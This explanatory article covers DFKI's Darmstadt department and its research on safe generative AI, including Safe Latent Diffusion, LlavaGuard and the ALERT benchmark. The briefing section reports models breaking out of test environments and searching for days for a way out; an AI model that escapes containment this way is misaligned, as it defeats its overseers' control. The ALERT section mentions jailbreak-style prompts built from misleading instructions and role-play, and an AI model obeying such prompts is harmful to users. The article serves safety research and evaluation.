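# DFKI's Foundations of Systems AI department in Darmstadt and its research on safe generative AI

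## How DFKI came to Darmstadt and what Kersting's department is for

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) is a non-profit public-private partnership founded in 1988. Since 2022 it has had a base at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt), south of Frankfurt in the state of Hesse. The computer scientist Kristian Kersting heads one of the three research departments there, Foundations of Systems AI (SAINT). Within SAINT, Patrick Schramowski leads a group on the safety of generative models. The group studies what these models learn from their training data and how to keep them from producing harmful text and images.

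A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a very large number of examples. The language models behind chatbots produce text one fragment of a word at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment based on the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats the process. It passes the input through many layers of arithmetic, each of which produces a long list of numbers. These lists are the model's internal representation of the input, also called activations or embeddings. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each number stands for, and it tends to give similar numbers to inputs with similar meanings. A researcher can therefore compare the numbers for harmless and harmful inputs, look for a pattern that separates them, and try to change that pattern while the model runs. Much of the Darmstadt safety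 work uses some version of this method.

### From laboratory to permanent site

DFKI receives both public and private money. Google has been a shareholder since 2015 and has paid for four projects there, according to a release on idw, a German science news service. DFKI announced that the federal government and seven states, including Hesse, had agreed to add 22 million euros a year, half of it federal. The agreement followed an international commission's review of seven years of DFKI's work, described in DFKI's *Successful evaluation* (2022).

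The Darmstadt site began with a letter of intent at the end of 2021, and DFKI announced a laboratory at the university on 9 June 2022. According to DFKI's *Strengthening basic AI research* (2022), Hesse planned to contribute six million euros over three years and had approved the first two million. Angela Dorn, then the state's science minister, hoped that DFKI's many company partners would help carry university research into business, while DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, wanted more basic research in machine learning, with industrial uses to follow in the medium term.

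All three department heads already held chairs at TU Darmstadt. Kersting heads the department for the foundations of Systems AI. Jan Peters heads robot learning (SAIROL) and is also the site's spokesperson. Carsten Binnig heads decision support (SAIDE), which in practice means automating the preparation and analysis of large amounts of data.

A DFKI laboratory has to qualify to become a permanent site. According to a release on idw, the one in Lower Saxony spent 2020 and 2021 working through a list of commercial, scientific and strategic criteria, and its managers counted grants, staff, publications and prizes. Darmstadt presumably went through a similar process. On 3 November 2025 Christoph Degen, a state secretary in Hesse's science ministry, handed DFKI a grant of a further 9.4 million euros to turn the laboratory into a permanent site, TU Darmstadt reported. The money comes from the digital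 ministry's budget, while the science ministry is responsible for the site. If Hesse also paid out all of the six million euros it had planned in 2022, its support totals 15.4 million. That sum has to cover work on robots and data analysis as well as Kersting's department.

The site then celebrated what TU Darmstadt's report *One year of DFKI in Darmstadt* (9 February 2026) calls its first anniversary. In 2022 DFKI had presented the department, SAINT, as a place for combining algorithms, without mentioning the safety of generative models. By the anniversary, SAINT's stated focus was "AI safety and traceable AI systems", with the aim of preventing undesirable behaviour and harmful output from models. The department also has a pilot system for crisis management that predicts how the parties to a crisis might act. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the announcement of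 the laboratory, probably contributed to the shift towards safety. SAINT still has its original purpose, which explains why it favours explicit rules more than many other safety groups do.

### The road sign in the village

Systems AI is the study of how to combine different AI methods into one sound system. DFKI compares it to systems biology, which studies how the parts of an organism act together. In DFKI's *Foundations of Systems AI*, Kersting gives the example of a road sign. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, recognises a sign very well. But to conclude that a 120 km/h sign makes no sense in a small village, Kersting would use logical and probabilistic representations.

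Some made-up numbers show how the two parts could work together. Suppose a car's camera picks up a dirty sign, and the neural network rates the image as nine times likelier to come from a "120" sign than from a "20" sign. On its own, the network would report 120. But the reasoning part knows that in villages, signs for 20 outnumber signs for 120 by a hundred to one. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 9 to 100, or a probability of about 8 percent, that the sign shows 120, so the car should slow down. On a motorway, where the background ratio is reversed, the same image gives odds of 900 to 1 in favour of 120, without any retraining of the network.

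Researchers call such combinations neuro-symbolic, with "neuro" referring to the neural network and "symbolic" to the rules or logic. Their main attraction is that people can read, check and correct the background knowledge. Krüger was referring to this approach in 2022 when he said that DFKI wanted a major role in the "third wave of AI". In the usual account, programmers wrote rules by hand in the first wave, machines learned from data in the second, and the third is supposed to combine the two. *3AI*, a project description from the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence (hessian.AI), gives a longer argument for combining them. Kersting and Peters coordinate the project with Mira Mezini and Stefan Roth. They believe that no single component will be enough for complex systems with human-like capabilities, and they want a way of programming that makes learning systems safer and easier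 to reproduce.

The prediction that one component will not be enough has not held up very well so far. General-purpose models now reason at a high level with no logic built in. Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group on safe and efficient learning in Tübingen, made this point at a press briefing on 25 August 2026 (Science Media Center, *Große Sprachmodelle*, 2026, an unedited machine transcript). He credited reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and gets a reward for solving them. He said it had taken models from being unable to do mathematics to a university-level grasp of it in about two years. The road sign example is also less convincing now, because a current model that accepts images would very likely remark on the odd speed limit in a photograph of the village street, although nobody ever wrote it a rule about villages.

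So the better argument for neuro-symbolic systems today is reliability. A network may well reach the right conclusion about the sign, but safety depends on whether anyone can be sure that it will do so every time.

### Can anyone write a rule into a neural network?

Kersting and Geiping disagreed on this point at the briefing, when someone asked whether developers can put values into a model in machine-readable form. Geiping thought the question was based on a misunderstanding of how these models work. He said that developers cannot write a rule into a neural network one to one, and instead train it on examples and situations and hope that the behaviour carries over to new ones.

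Kersting did not agree. He replied that this might describe what companies do at present, but that combining rules with networks is exactly what neuro-symbolic AI does, and he gave two examples from Darmstadt. One was LlavaGuard, a model that checks images against a safety policy its user writes in plain text. The other was work on activations, which he explained as how strongly each neuron in the network responds at a given moment. Researchers can attach a meaning to some of these responses and add a logical rule that turns a response down when it goes up. He said this can be done, but did not claim that it is always the solution.

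The LlavaGuard example supports Kersting's case less than he wanted. Users can rewrite the policy without retraining the model, which is a real gain, but a neural network still has to interpret the policy, and nothing guarantees that it will apply the words as the user meant them. The example therefore doesn't refute Geiping's claim. The work on activations is a better counterexample. "If this value passes that level, reduce it" is an exact instruction that a computer will carry out without fail. But the researcher's view of what the value represents is still a guess, though perhaps a very good one, because the value's meaning came from training and no person assigned it.

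Anne Lauscher, a professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg and the third member of the panel, took a position close to this. She said her field has methods for finding a value dimension inside a model and controlling the model through it. These methods work to a degree, but she called them brittle and warned of unintended side effects. Kersting added an old difficulty from knowledge representation, called the qualification problem. If someone tries to list all the conditions under which a car starts, he suggested, the list keeps growing. The problem applies to moral rules at least as much as to cars, and a better connection between rules and networks would not solve it.

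The most impressive recent case of a learned model working with a symbolic system comes from mathematics. Several of the strongest AI results of 2026 are proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The model produces the proof and the checker, which has learned nothing from data, verifies it, so readers do not have to trust the model. This shows that a symbolic component can provide certainty that a network cannot provide for itself, but not that the logic belongs inside the network, because the checker can run after the model has found the whole argument. The method is also not easily applied to the safety of generative models, because a proof checker needs an exact statement and "this picture is harmful" is not exact.

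The briefing also gave an idea of how Kersting thinks about AI risk. He accepted that language models can do considerable damage, but objected when Geiping said that models had broken out of their test environments mainly because they were "motivated" to solve test tasks. Kersting replied that models have no motivation, and that the developer had turned down the safety measures and told the models to try to get out. Geiping thought the choice of word mattered little. He said that using the internet was an instrumental goal, a step towards solving the task the model had been given, and he had already pointed out that models from half a year earlier could not have kept up such an effort. Kersting later compared the case to a crash test in which a car drives through the wall and hits a spectator. Nobody would be impressed by the car's capabilities, he said; people would ask about the safety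 precautions at the test site. Geiping seems to have the stronger argument, because poor precautions explain how a model could get out but not why it was able to keep looking for a way for days. Kersting did agree that independent testing is needed, and argued for a German AI safety institute on the British model.

### One set of people, several institutions

The Science Media Center introduced Kersting that day as a professor at TU Darmstadt and co-director of hessian.AI, without mentioning DFKI, although LlavaGuard came up in the discussion as something "we" have. This is typical, and it makes the department's work hard to separate from that of the other two institutions.

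Kersting's university group is the Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Lab (AIML Lab). It is legally separate from DFKI, but the two are neighbours and share staff. Some projects are clearly on the university's side. For example, TU Darmstadt named the AIML Lab as its participant in SOOFI, a project to build an open European language model for industry. The federal economics ministry supports the project with 20 million euros.

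hessian.AI is a network of 13 universities in the state. In a brochure from the Hessian Digital Ministry (2023), it counted the new DFKI laboratory among the proofs of its own appeal. Its funding has recently changed form. The state used to support it through separate grants, among them the one in *12 Million Euros for AI Center hessian.AI*. For 2026 to 2031 that money forms part of the universities' basic budget, according to the Hessian Ministry of Science's *Fragen und Antworten zum Hessischen Hochschulpakt 2026–2031* (2025). The change comes at an awkward moment, since the same agreement cuts the universities' budget by 1.3 percent in 2026 before restoring it the year after. hessian.AI's service centre, which gives start-ups and smaller firms access to computing power and training, has federal money until 2027, as *Federal funding for hessian.AI Service Center until 2027* reports.

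The largest recent addition is a cluster of excellence, a big German university research programme funded through a national competition. TU Darmstadt won one in May 2025 for Reasonable Artificial Intelligence. Funding for the new clusters began in 2026 and runs for seven years, according to a release on idw. At the briefing, Kersting called the Darmstadt one "our" cluster and said its subject was joining rules and networks. Binnig also holds a state-funded professorship that supports the cluster, according to DFKI's *Prof. Carsten Binnig receives LOEWE-Spitzen-Professur*. The university's cluster and DFKI's department therefore share people and a research question.

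DFKI has its own centre for trusted AI, called CERTAIN. The Saarland Informatics Campus reported that Kevin Baum, deputy head of another DFKI department, took on the task of building it up.

Patrick Schramowski is also affiliated with both the university and DFKI. His profile on the AIML Lab's website, *Patrick Schramowski*, lists an address at each and gives his title as research group leader at DFKI. DFKI's page, *Dr. rer. nat. Patrick Schramowski*, also places him in Foundations of Systems AI. *Patrick Schramowski* on The Org, a website that collects organisation charts, lists him as deputy head of SAINT from November 2022, but his own profile does not mention that post, so it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed.

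According to the profile, Schramowski was a doctoral student in Kersting's university lab from 2017 to 2023 and has been a researcher at DFKI since 2022, so he held both positions for a year or more. The research he became known for, on moral bias in language models, began in 2019, three years before DFKI had a laboratory in Darmstadt.

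## From moral bias in language models to safer image generation, 2019 to 2023

The work began in 2019, when Sophie Jentzsch, Schramowski, Constantin Rothkopf and Kersting used a language model to compute embeddings for questions such as "Should I kill people?" and for a yes and a no answer to each. They measured how close each question was to its two answers and took the difference. For acts that most people condemn, "no" tended to be closer. The model had learned this from ordinary text without being taught it, because people write about killing differently from how they write about greeting a friend.

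Other researchers had already found that language models pick up prejudices in the same way, for instance about gender. The Darmstadt group added that the models also pick up norms most people would want to keep. Schramowski's later papers build on this idea. A model that has learned from unfiltered data has also learned what people find objectionable, and researchers can use that to steer it.

### The moral direction

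The 2019 test was awkward to use because every input had to be a question with two answers. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) replaced the test with a single line through the representation space of BERT, an early language model from Google. They called this line the moral direction. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2022.

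They started from a list of verbs: good ones such as "thank", bad ones such as "murder", and neutral ones such as "eat". (The supplement lists 64, though the methods section gives the number as 54.) They put each verb into ten question templates, such as "Is it okay to ...?" and "Should I ...?", computed an embedding for every question and averaged the ten. Each verb thus became one point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Then they applied principal component analysis, a standard way to find the straight line along which a cloud of points spreads out most. That line accounted for 25.64 percent of the variation among the points. To score any new phrase, one multiplies its embedding **u** by **m**, a vector of length one that points along the line:

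$$\text{score}(\mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{m}$$

The result is the phrase's position on the line. The group rescaled the scores so that the most negative phrase, "kill people", was at −1.

For comparison, the researchers put 117 yes-or-no moral questions to 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They converted the share of yes answers to the same scale from −1 to 1. The model's scores correlated with the answers at 0.78 in Darmstadt and 0.79 online, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A linear fit would therefore account for about 60 percent of the variation in people's answers. The scores also responded to context, since "killing time" scored 0.4.

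The result depended a good deal on the choice of verbs. Principal component analysis receives no labels, but a list that runs from torture to hugs already contains the moral distinction. When the group used three random sets of common verbs instead, the correlation with the Darmstadt answers fell to 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. A new set of good and bad verbs that shared none with the first gave almost the same direction, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two. So the direction is robust, but finding it reliably requires choosing verbs with the contrast between good and bad roughly in mind.

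The line may also not be purely moral. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1, well below "killing time", while "greeting" scored 0.8. This looks more like a scale of pleasantness with some morality mixed in. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, although the Darmstadt volunteers were evenly split on it and the online participants mostly approved.

Even a perfect correlation with survey answers would show only that a model has absorbed social norms from text. It wouldn't show that the model understands why killing is wrong, or that it could judge a case unlike anything in its training data. Schramowski and colleagues write that they don't aim to show that language models can "understand" morality, that the norms come from the unknown group of people who wrote the training texts, and that nobody should use the scores for actual advice. They still conclude that putting human values into AI systems may eventually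 be possible, and they suggest adding logical rules for moral reasoning, which fits the neuro-symbolic programme of Kersting's later department.

The group used the score only as a filter for generated text, where understanding matters less. At each step, the filter takes the most likely next words from GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, and adds each candidate to the text so far. It then scores each resulting sequence with BERT's moral direction and discards candidates that fall below a threshold, but always keeps at least five. The group tested the filter on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 openings for a model to continue, and used an automatic tool to rate the toxicity of the results. The share of toxic openings with at least one toxic continuation among several fell from 87 percent to 31 percent. For harmless openings, it fell from 47 percent to 7 percent.

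Some of that improvement came from changing the settings GPT-2 used to pick words. With the new settings but no filter, the figures were already 71 and 29 percent. The filter more than halved them and did better than PPLM, the best competing method, which scored 49 and 17 percent. It also required no change to GPT-2.

### Flagging pictures in datasets

The research moved to images because of a documentation problem. Question 16 of a widely used questionnaire for describing datasets is whether any of the data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety if viewed directly. A million pictures are too many to check by hand. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) used a model for the first pass and named the method Q16.

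The group used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures paired with text to place each picture near its description. CLIP can classify a picture by which of two sentences lies closer to it, for example "This image is about something positive" or the same sentence with "negative". To improve on these hand-written sentences, the group adjusted the numbers that represented them and left CLIP unchanged. The training examples came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from immoral to moral. Sixty pictures were enough to bring accuracy above 90 percent, and the full training set of 1,506 brought it to 96.3 percent. The best conventional image network in the comparison reached 85 percent.

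Q16 then flagged 40,501 pictures in ImageNet, about 3 percent of one of the most widely used image datasets, and 43,395 in OpenImages, another dataset. Many of the flagged ImageNet pictures were not very offensive. The largest groups showed gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and the classifier also flagged ticks and spiders. But it also found swastikas and scenes of torture, as well as misogynistic pictures that an earlier manual search had missed. Schramowski and colleagues advise against deleting flagged pictures automatically, because the classifier mostly reflects the moral views of the people who rated the examples. They recommend that a person review and describe the selection instead.

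### Safe Latent Diffusion

Both of these papers give university and hessian.AI addresses for Schramowski and Kersting. DFKI first appears in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, November 2022), which was later presented at CVPR 2023, a leading computer vision conference. The paper lists DFKI as its first affiliation and acknowledges support from DFKI's "SAINT" project. But the documentation of the accompanying test set describes its creators as a group at TU Darmstadt and lists DFKI only as a funder.

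The group worked with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Its developers had trained it on more than two billion captioned pictures from the web, including those the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate. Like other diffusion models, it starts from random noise and removes it in steps, usually about 50. It works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise in the current latent, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. After the last step, the program converts the latent to pixels.

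The prompt has its effect through the estimate. The network computes one estimate without any text and another with the prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the estimate without text, $c_p$ is the encoded prompt and $\epsilon(z_t, c_p)$ is the estimate with it. The guidance scale $s_g$ sets how strongly the picture follows the prompt. This technique is called classifier-free guidance.

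Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third estimate, for a text that describes what the picture should not contain. The standard text is a list of 20 terms, from "hate" and "nudity" to "weapons" and "cruelty", and users can edit it. With $c_S$ as the encoded form of this text, the formula becomes

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma]$$

$$\gamma = \mu\,[\epsilon(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon(z_t)] + s_m \nu_t$$

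The safety term $\gamma$ pushes the estimate away from the unsafe text. The factor $\mu$ sets the strength of this push separately for each number in the latent. Where $\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S)$ is below a threshold $\lambda$, $\mu$ is the size of that difference times a safety scale $s_S$, capped at 1. Elsewhere, $\mu$ is 0. (The printed formula has "max" where this cap needs "min", but the accompanying explanation, that a larger scale sets more values to 1, makes sense only with a cap.) The last part, $s_m \nu_t$, is momentum, where $\nu_t$ is a running average of earlier safety terms and $s_m$ is its weight, so a push that continues in one direction grows stronger.

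The following example uses invented numbers to show one step for two values of a latent, with $s_g = 10$, $s_S = 1000$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and no momentum.

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate without text | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Estimate with the prompt | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Estimate with the unsafe text | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Prompt minus unsafe text | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Factor $\mu$ | 1 | 0 |
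| Safety term $\gamma$ | 0.05 | 0 |
| Guided estimate, ordinary | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Guided estimate, with safety term | −0.20 | 0.60 |

For the first number, the prompt and the unsafe text both raise the estimate, and their difference of −0.03 is below the threshold. Multiplying its size by 1000 gives 30, which the cap reduces to 1. The safety term is then 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and the guided estimate is 0.10 + 10 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −0.20. If the latent holds 0.50 at this position and the program subtracts a tenth of the estimate, the new value is 0.52, compared with 0.47 under ordinary guidance. The second number changes as it would without the method.

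This test for where to push is rather crude. Suppose the estimates were 0.10 without text, 0.08 with the prompt and 0.05 with the unsafe text. The prompt again moves the estimate in the unsafe direction, this time downwards, but the prompt estimate minus the unsafe one is now +0.03, so the method does nothing. The method still works well, probably in part because the latent holds thousands of numbers.

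Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings, from Weak to Max. The weaker ones wait up to 15 steps before applying the push, to preserve the picture's overall composition. Max applies it from the first step and sets $\lambda$ to 1, which in effect removes the test and applies the push almost everywhere.

### The I2P test and its results

To measure the effect, the group collected 4,703 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion and called the set Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). They searched a public gallery of generated images for 26 terms in seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content, and took the prompts behind the top results. Most of these prompts look harmless. An automatic tool rated only 1.5 percent of them as toxic, so a list of forbidden words would have caught very few of them.

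They generated ten pictures per prompt and counted a picture as inappropriate if it was flagged by either Q16, their own classifier from earlier in the year, or NudeNet, which detects nudity. The table gives these 2022 results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, along with two measures of image quality on other prompts. FID compares generated pictures with real photographs, and lower is better. The last column is the share of judgements in which people found the picture made with the method at least as good as the ordinary one.

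| Setting | Inappropriate pictures | FID | Judged as good or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 39% | 14.43 | – |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 | 63.7% |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 | 62.4% |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 | 63.1% |
| Max | 9% | 18.76 | 63.6% |

The true relative effect may be even larger. According to Schramowski and colleagues, the share of harmless pictures that Q16 wrongly flags is about the same as the share of all pictures it flags at the Max setting. If that is right, the true rate was closer to a third without the method and close to zero at Max. The researchers also tried the unsafe text as a negative prompt, an existing feature that replaces the estimate made without text with the estimate for unwanted text, and the rate was 18 percent.

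Their claim that image quality does not suffer is weaker. FID got worse with each increase in strength. The human judgements look better, but the 63 percent includes people who had no preference, so people preferred the ordinary picture in more than a third of cases.

The group also advises against removing all inappropriate material from training data, because the method needs a model that has learned what such material looks like. Their results for Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual content, only partly support this advice. Filtering had barely helped with other kinds of inappropriate content, and the overall rate on I2P was 40 percent. Even for sexual prompts, the rate had only fallen from 35 to 29 percent. But guidance worked about as well on the filtered model, bringing the overall rate down to 10 percent, so the method may not need much of the removed material.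 This could be because the text encoder had not gone through the same filtering.

The method also reduced one ethnic bias without removing it. When the group combined the names of 50 countries with the word "body", more than 75 percent of the pictures for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35 percent. The Strong setting reduced the rate to 12 percent for Japan and about 9 percent on average, but countries with high rates before still tended to have higher rates afterwards. Guidance of this kind protects people who want it but does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who controls the model can switch it off.

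In *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) then found inappropriate output in a range of other image generators and tested ways to suppress it while the models run.

Guidance can also correct imbalances in generated pictures. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, looked at pictures of 150 occupations and found that Stable Diffusion exaggerated the gender imbalance of its training data for 56 percent of them. For each picture of a firefighter, for example, their method in effect flips a coin and guides the picture towards a male or a female appearance. Over many pictures the shares come out roughly even, and users with a different idea of fairness can set other proportions.

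### How the method compares now

Researchers still use Safe Latent Diffusion as a baseline, and its results depend a lot on how they measure them. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used the original pair of classifiers. On I2P, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced harmful images 42.2 percent of the time, and Safe Latent Diffusion's Max setting reduced this to 12.7 percent. The five other existing methods tested, most of them newer, all had higher rates, although some preserved image quality better.

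They also found a flaw in the list of 20 terms. Different kinds of harm push the picture in different directions and partly cancel each other out. In one test on sexual prompts, an unsafe text about sexual content alone cut the harmful rate from 67.2 to 3.2 percent, while a text covering every category cut it only to 48.8 percent. A text about hate alone slightly increased the harmful rate. The 48.8 percent is much higher than the overall rate of 12.7 percent, so that test may have used harder prompts or a weaker setting. At each step, their correction uses only the category that best matches the emerging picture, which lowers the overall rate to 10.2 percent.

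Other comparisons are less favorable. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports success rates on selected I2P prompts, where higher is better. The Max setting averages 39.5 percent, only slightly above the unmodified model's 35.0 percent and far below the new method's 73.6 percent. On self-harm prompts it scores 5.0 percent, against 43.3 percent for the unmodified model. This differs so much from the earlier results that the two measures can't be capturing the same thing. The older method's remaining advantage is mostly convenience. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) recommends it where time matters, because it needs no training and users can choose the strength.

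Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, report that 36 percent of pictures generated on I2P were inappropriate with no safety method, 19 percent with Safe Latent Diffusion and 6 percent with their own method. The 19 percent matches the original result for Safe Latent Diffusion's Medium setting, so they may not have used the strongest version. In their method, a language model rewrites risky prompts, the generator denoises as usual, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, checks the finished picture. By 2024 the Darmstadt group was building a checker of this kind itself, LlavaGuard.

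## Judging images and testing language models across languages, 2024 to 2026

Safe Latent Diffusion works only while a generator is producing a picture, so it cannot screen existing datasets or pictures that a platform receives from elsewhere. The group's 2022 classifier, Q16, can judge finished pictures, but it applies one fixed idea of what is objectionable. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) add in *LlavaGuard* that the rules themselves vary. Cannabis, for example, is legal in only some countries, so no fixed classifier can be right everywhere.

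LlavaGuard is a vision-language model that reads a written safety policy together with each picture and judges whether the picture complies. The first version, *LlavaGuard* (2024), came in sizes from 7 to 34 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. The group presented a set of smaller models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Like much of the Darmstadt work, LlavaGuard is attributed to two institutions. Heise's *AI software sorts image content and evaluates content* presented it as the work of Kersting's AIML Lab, while DFKI lists *LLavaGuard* among its own publications.

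### One picture under two policies

The default policy has nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies. Each has one list of things a picture should not contain and another of things it can contain. For weapons, the policy rules out illegal weapons shown with intent to promote violence and allows weapons in a legal and safe setting. A user can move an item from one list to the other, or switch off a whole category by declaring it "non-violating".

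LlavaGuard outputs a rating (safe or unsafe), the best-fitting category and a written rationale. One photograph in the test set shows the Twin Towers burning on 11 September 2001. Under the default policy, LlavaGuard assigns it to the disasters category and rates it unsafe because it shows an event that killed thousands and may distress viewers. When the policy permits images of disasters, LlavaGuard still identifies the attacks and chooses the same category, but rates the photograph safe, citing the policy.

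The first verdict is debatable because the default policy allows respectful news coverage and factual material about historical disasters, and the photograph alone doesn't show whether it comes from a news report.

### Teaching a model to follow a changed policy

The training pictures came mostly from the Socio-Moral Image Database, which the group had already used for Q16. The database has many violent pictures but almost no sexual content, so the researchers added pictures from web searches until every category had at least 100. Human annotators then gave each picture a category and one of four grades, from highly unsafe to generally safe. The dataset has 5,466 examples, including the variations described below, and 824 of them are for testing.

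A model trained on only one policy can ignore the policy text and memorise the verdicts. To prevent this, the researchers took pictures rated unsafe, declared the relevant category non-violating and changed the correct answer to safe. Those examples alone would teach the model to answer "safe" whenever a policy mentions an exception, so the researchers also made examples in which the policy declares up to three unrelated categories non-violating and the picture remains unsafe. To get both kinds right, the model has to check whether the exception applies to the picture.

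A larger model, Llava-34B, wrote the rationales after receiving the correct rating and category. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them at 9.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.8 for rationales written without that information. For policy exceptions, Llava-34B only described the picture, and the researchers appended a standard sentence stating that the policy explicitly allows such content. The second Twin Towers rationale repeats that sentence almost word for word. LlavaGuard also outputs the rating first, so the rating is already fixed when the model generates the rationale. A moderator can use the rationale to check the rating, but the rationale is poor evidence of how the model reached that rating.

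### How accurate it is

Helff and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe pictures and on unsafe ones, so a model that calls everything safe gets 50 percent. They also measure the policy exception rate (PER), the share of switched-off cases that a model gets right, and combine the two in a policy exception score (PES):

$$\text{PES} = \frac{2 \times \text{PER} \times \text{Acc}}{\text{PER} + \text{Acc}}$$

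In the table, the exception rates follow from solving this formula for PER with the published accuracy and PES. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe pictures caught | Exceptions right (PER) | PES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion | 90.8 | 91.4 | 89 | 89.9 |
| LlavaGuard, 0.5 billion | 88.7 | 86.7 | 86 | 87.1 |
| Siglip2Guard | 73.7 | 75.6 | 24 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 56.0 | 82 | 77.3 |
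| ImageGuard | 71.0 | 83.3 | 17 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 70.8 | 60.0 | 52 | 60.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 66.9 | 45.2 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.3 | 0.6 | 100 | 66.9 |

The last row shows a flaw in the combined score. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safeguard from Meta, classified nearly every picture as safe. Since "safe" is the right answer to every policy exception, it got all of them right and received a better PES than ImageGuard, which detected most of the unsafe pictures. The separate columns are more informative than the combined score.

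LlavaGuard also had an advantage, because the test pictures and their labels come from the same collection as its training data, while most rivals were trained on other definitions of "unsafe". The fairest comparison is Siglip2Guard, a lighter image model that the group trained on the same data, which was 17 points less accurate than the larger LlavaGuard. Q16 reached only 69.7 percent even though its training data included some of the test pictures. So the data alone doesn't explain LlavaGuard's result. The method also works on Qwen models, two of which reached 88.7 and 89.7 percent with the same training.

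The evidence that the model can adapt to different policies is weaker than the evidence that it is accurate. The exception test only turns off whole categories, using a kind of statement the model saw in training. A platform would more likely want to move one item between the lists or write a new category, and PES doesn't measure either. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators worked largely from the default policy and encourage others to collect labels under other policies.

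### Auditing a dataset and checking a generator

The researchers first ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. It placed 105,000 of them in one of the nine categories but rated only 20,000 unsafe, about half as many as Q16 had flagged. Most of the difference probably comes from pictures of weapons. LlavaGuard put 36,000 pictures in the category for weapons and substance abuse and rated 11,000 of these unsafe, whereas Q16 did not separate harmless pictures of weapons from the rest. The smallest LlavaGuard model needs 0.075 seconds per picture on one data-centre graphics chip, so it could process ImageNet in about 27 hours.

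Removing the 20,000 pictures barely changed the overall accuracy of an image classifier trained on the rest, which was 67.4 percent compared with 67.2 before. But the filter removed up to 55 percent of the images in some classes, including assault rifles and syringes, and someone building a medical system would want to keep the syringe images. On the ten classes that lost the most images, accuracy fell from 53.6 to 46.9 percent.

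For the second application, the group generated 11,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from about 1,100 of the I2P prompts. LlavaGuard rated 20 percent of the pictures unsafe. It only reviews finished pictures, so a service would still have to block the unsafe ones or generate new ones. Human reviewers who looked at LlavaGuard's answers on real and generated pictures agreed with 88 percent of the ratings, 87 percent of the categories and 81 percent of the rationales. Reviewing existing answers tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

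Other developers now also build safeguards that take a written policy. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) cites SingGuard, which handles text and images, and a CVPR 2026 benchmark for policy-adaptive image safeguards. For text, *SafePro* (2026) compared two safeguards on unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which accepts new policies, detected only 50.5 percent of the instructions, and Qwen3Guard, which has fixed policies, detected 10.9 percent. The OpenAI model is more than twice as large and reasons before it answers, so the flexible policy may not explain the whole gap.

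### ALERT: counting safe answers

Researchers can also use an automatic judge to measure how safe a language model is. They give the model thousands of risky prompts and count how many answers the judge passes. In *ALERT*, Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), including Schramowski and Kersting, built such a test with researchers in Rome and elsewhere. It has six broad risk categories: hate, crime, controlled substances, sexual content, self-harm and weapons. These divide into 32 narrower ones, such as tax evasion or propaganda, so users can leave out whatever their law or policy permits.

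About 10,000 of the prompts came from a collection Anthropic had published, in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a model. The researchers sorted these prompts into categories with keywords and a classifier. For categories that had few, they generated more prompts from templates and had a language model reword them, bringing the total to about 15,000. Another 30,000 are versions meant to trick the model, for example by adding misleading instructions or asking it to play a role.

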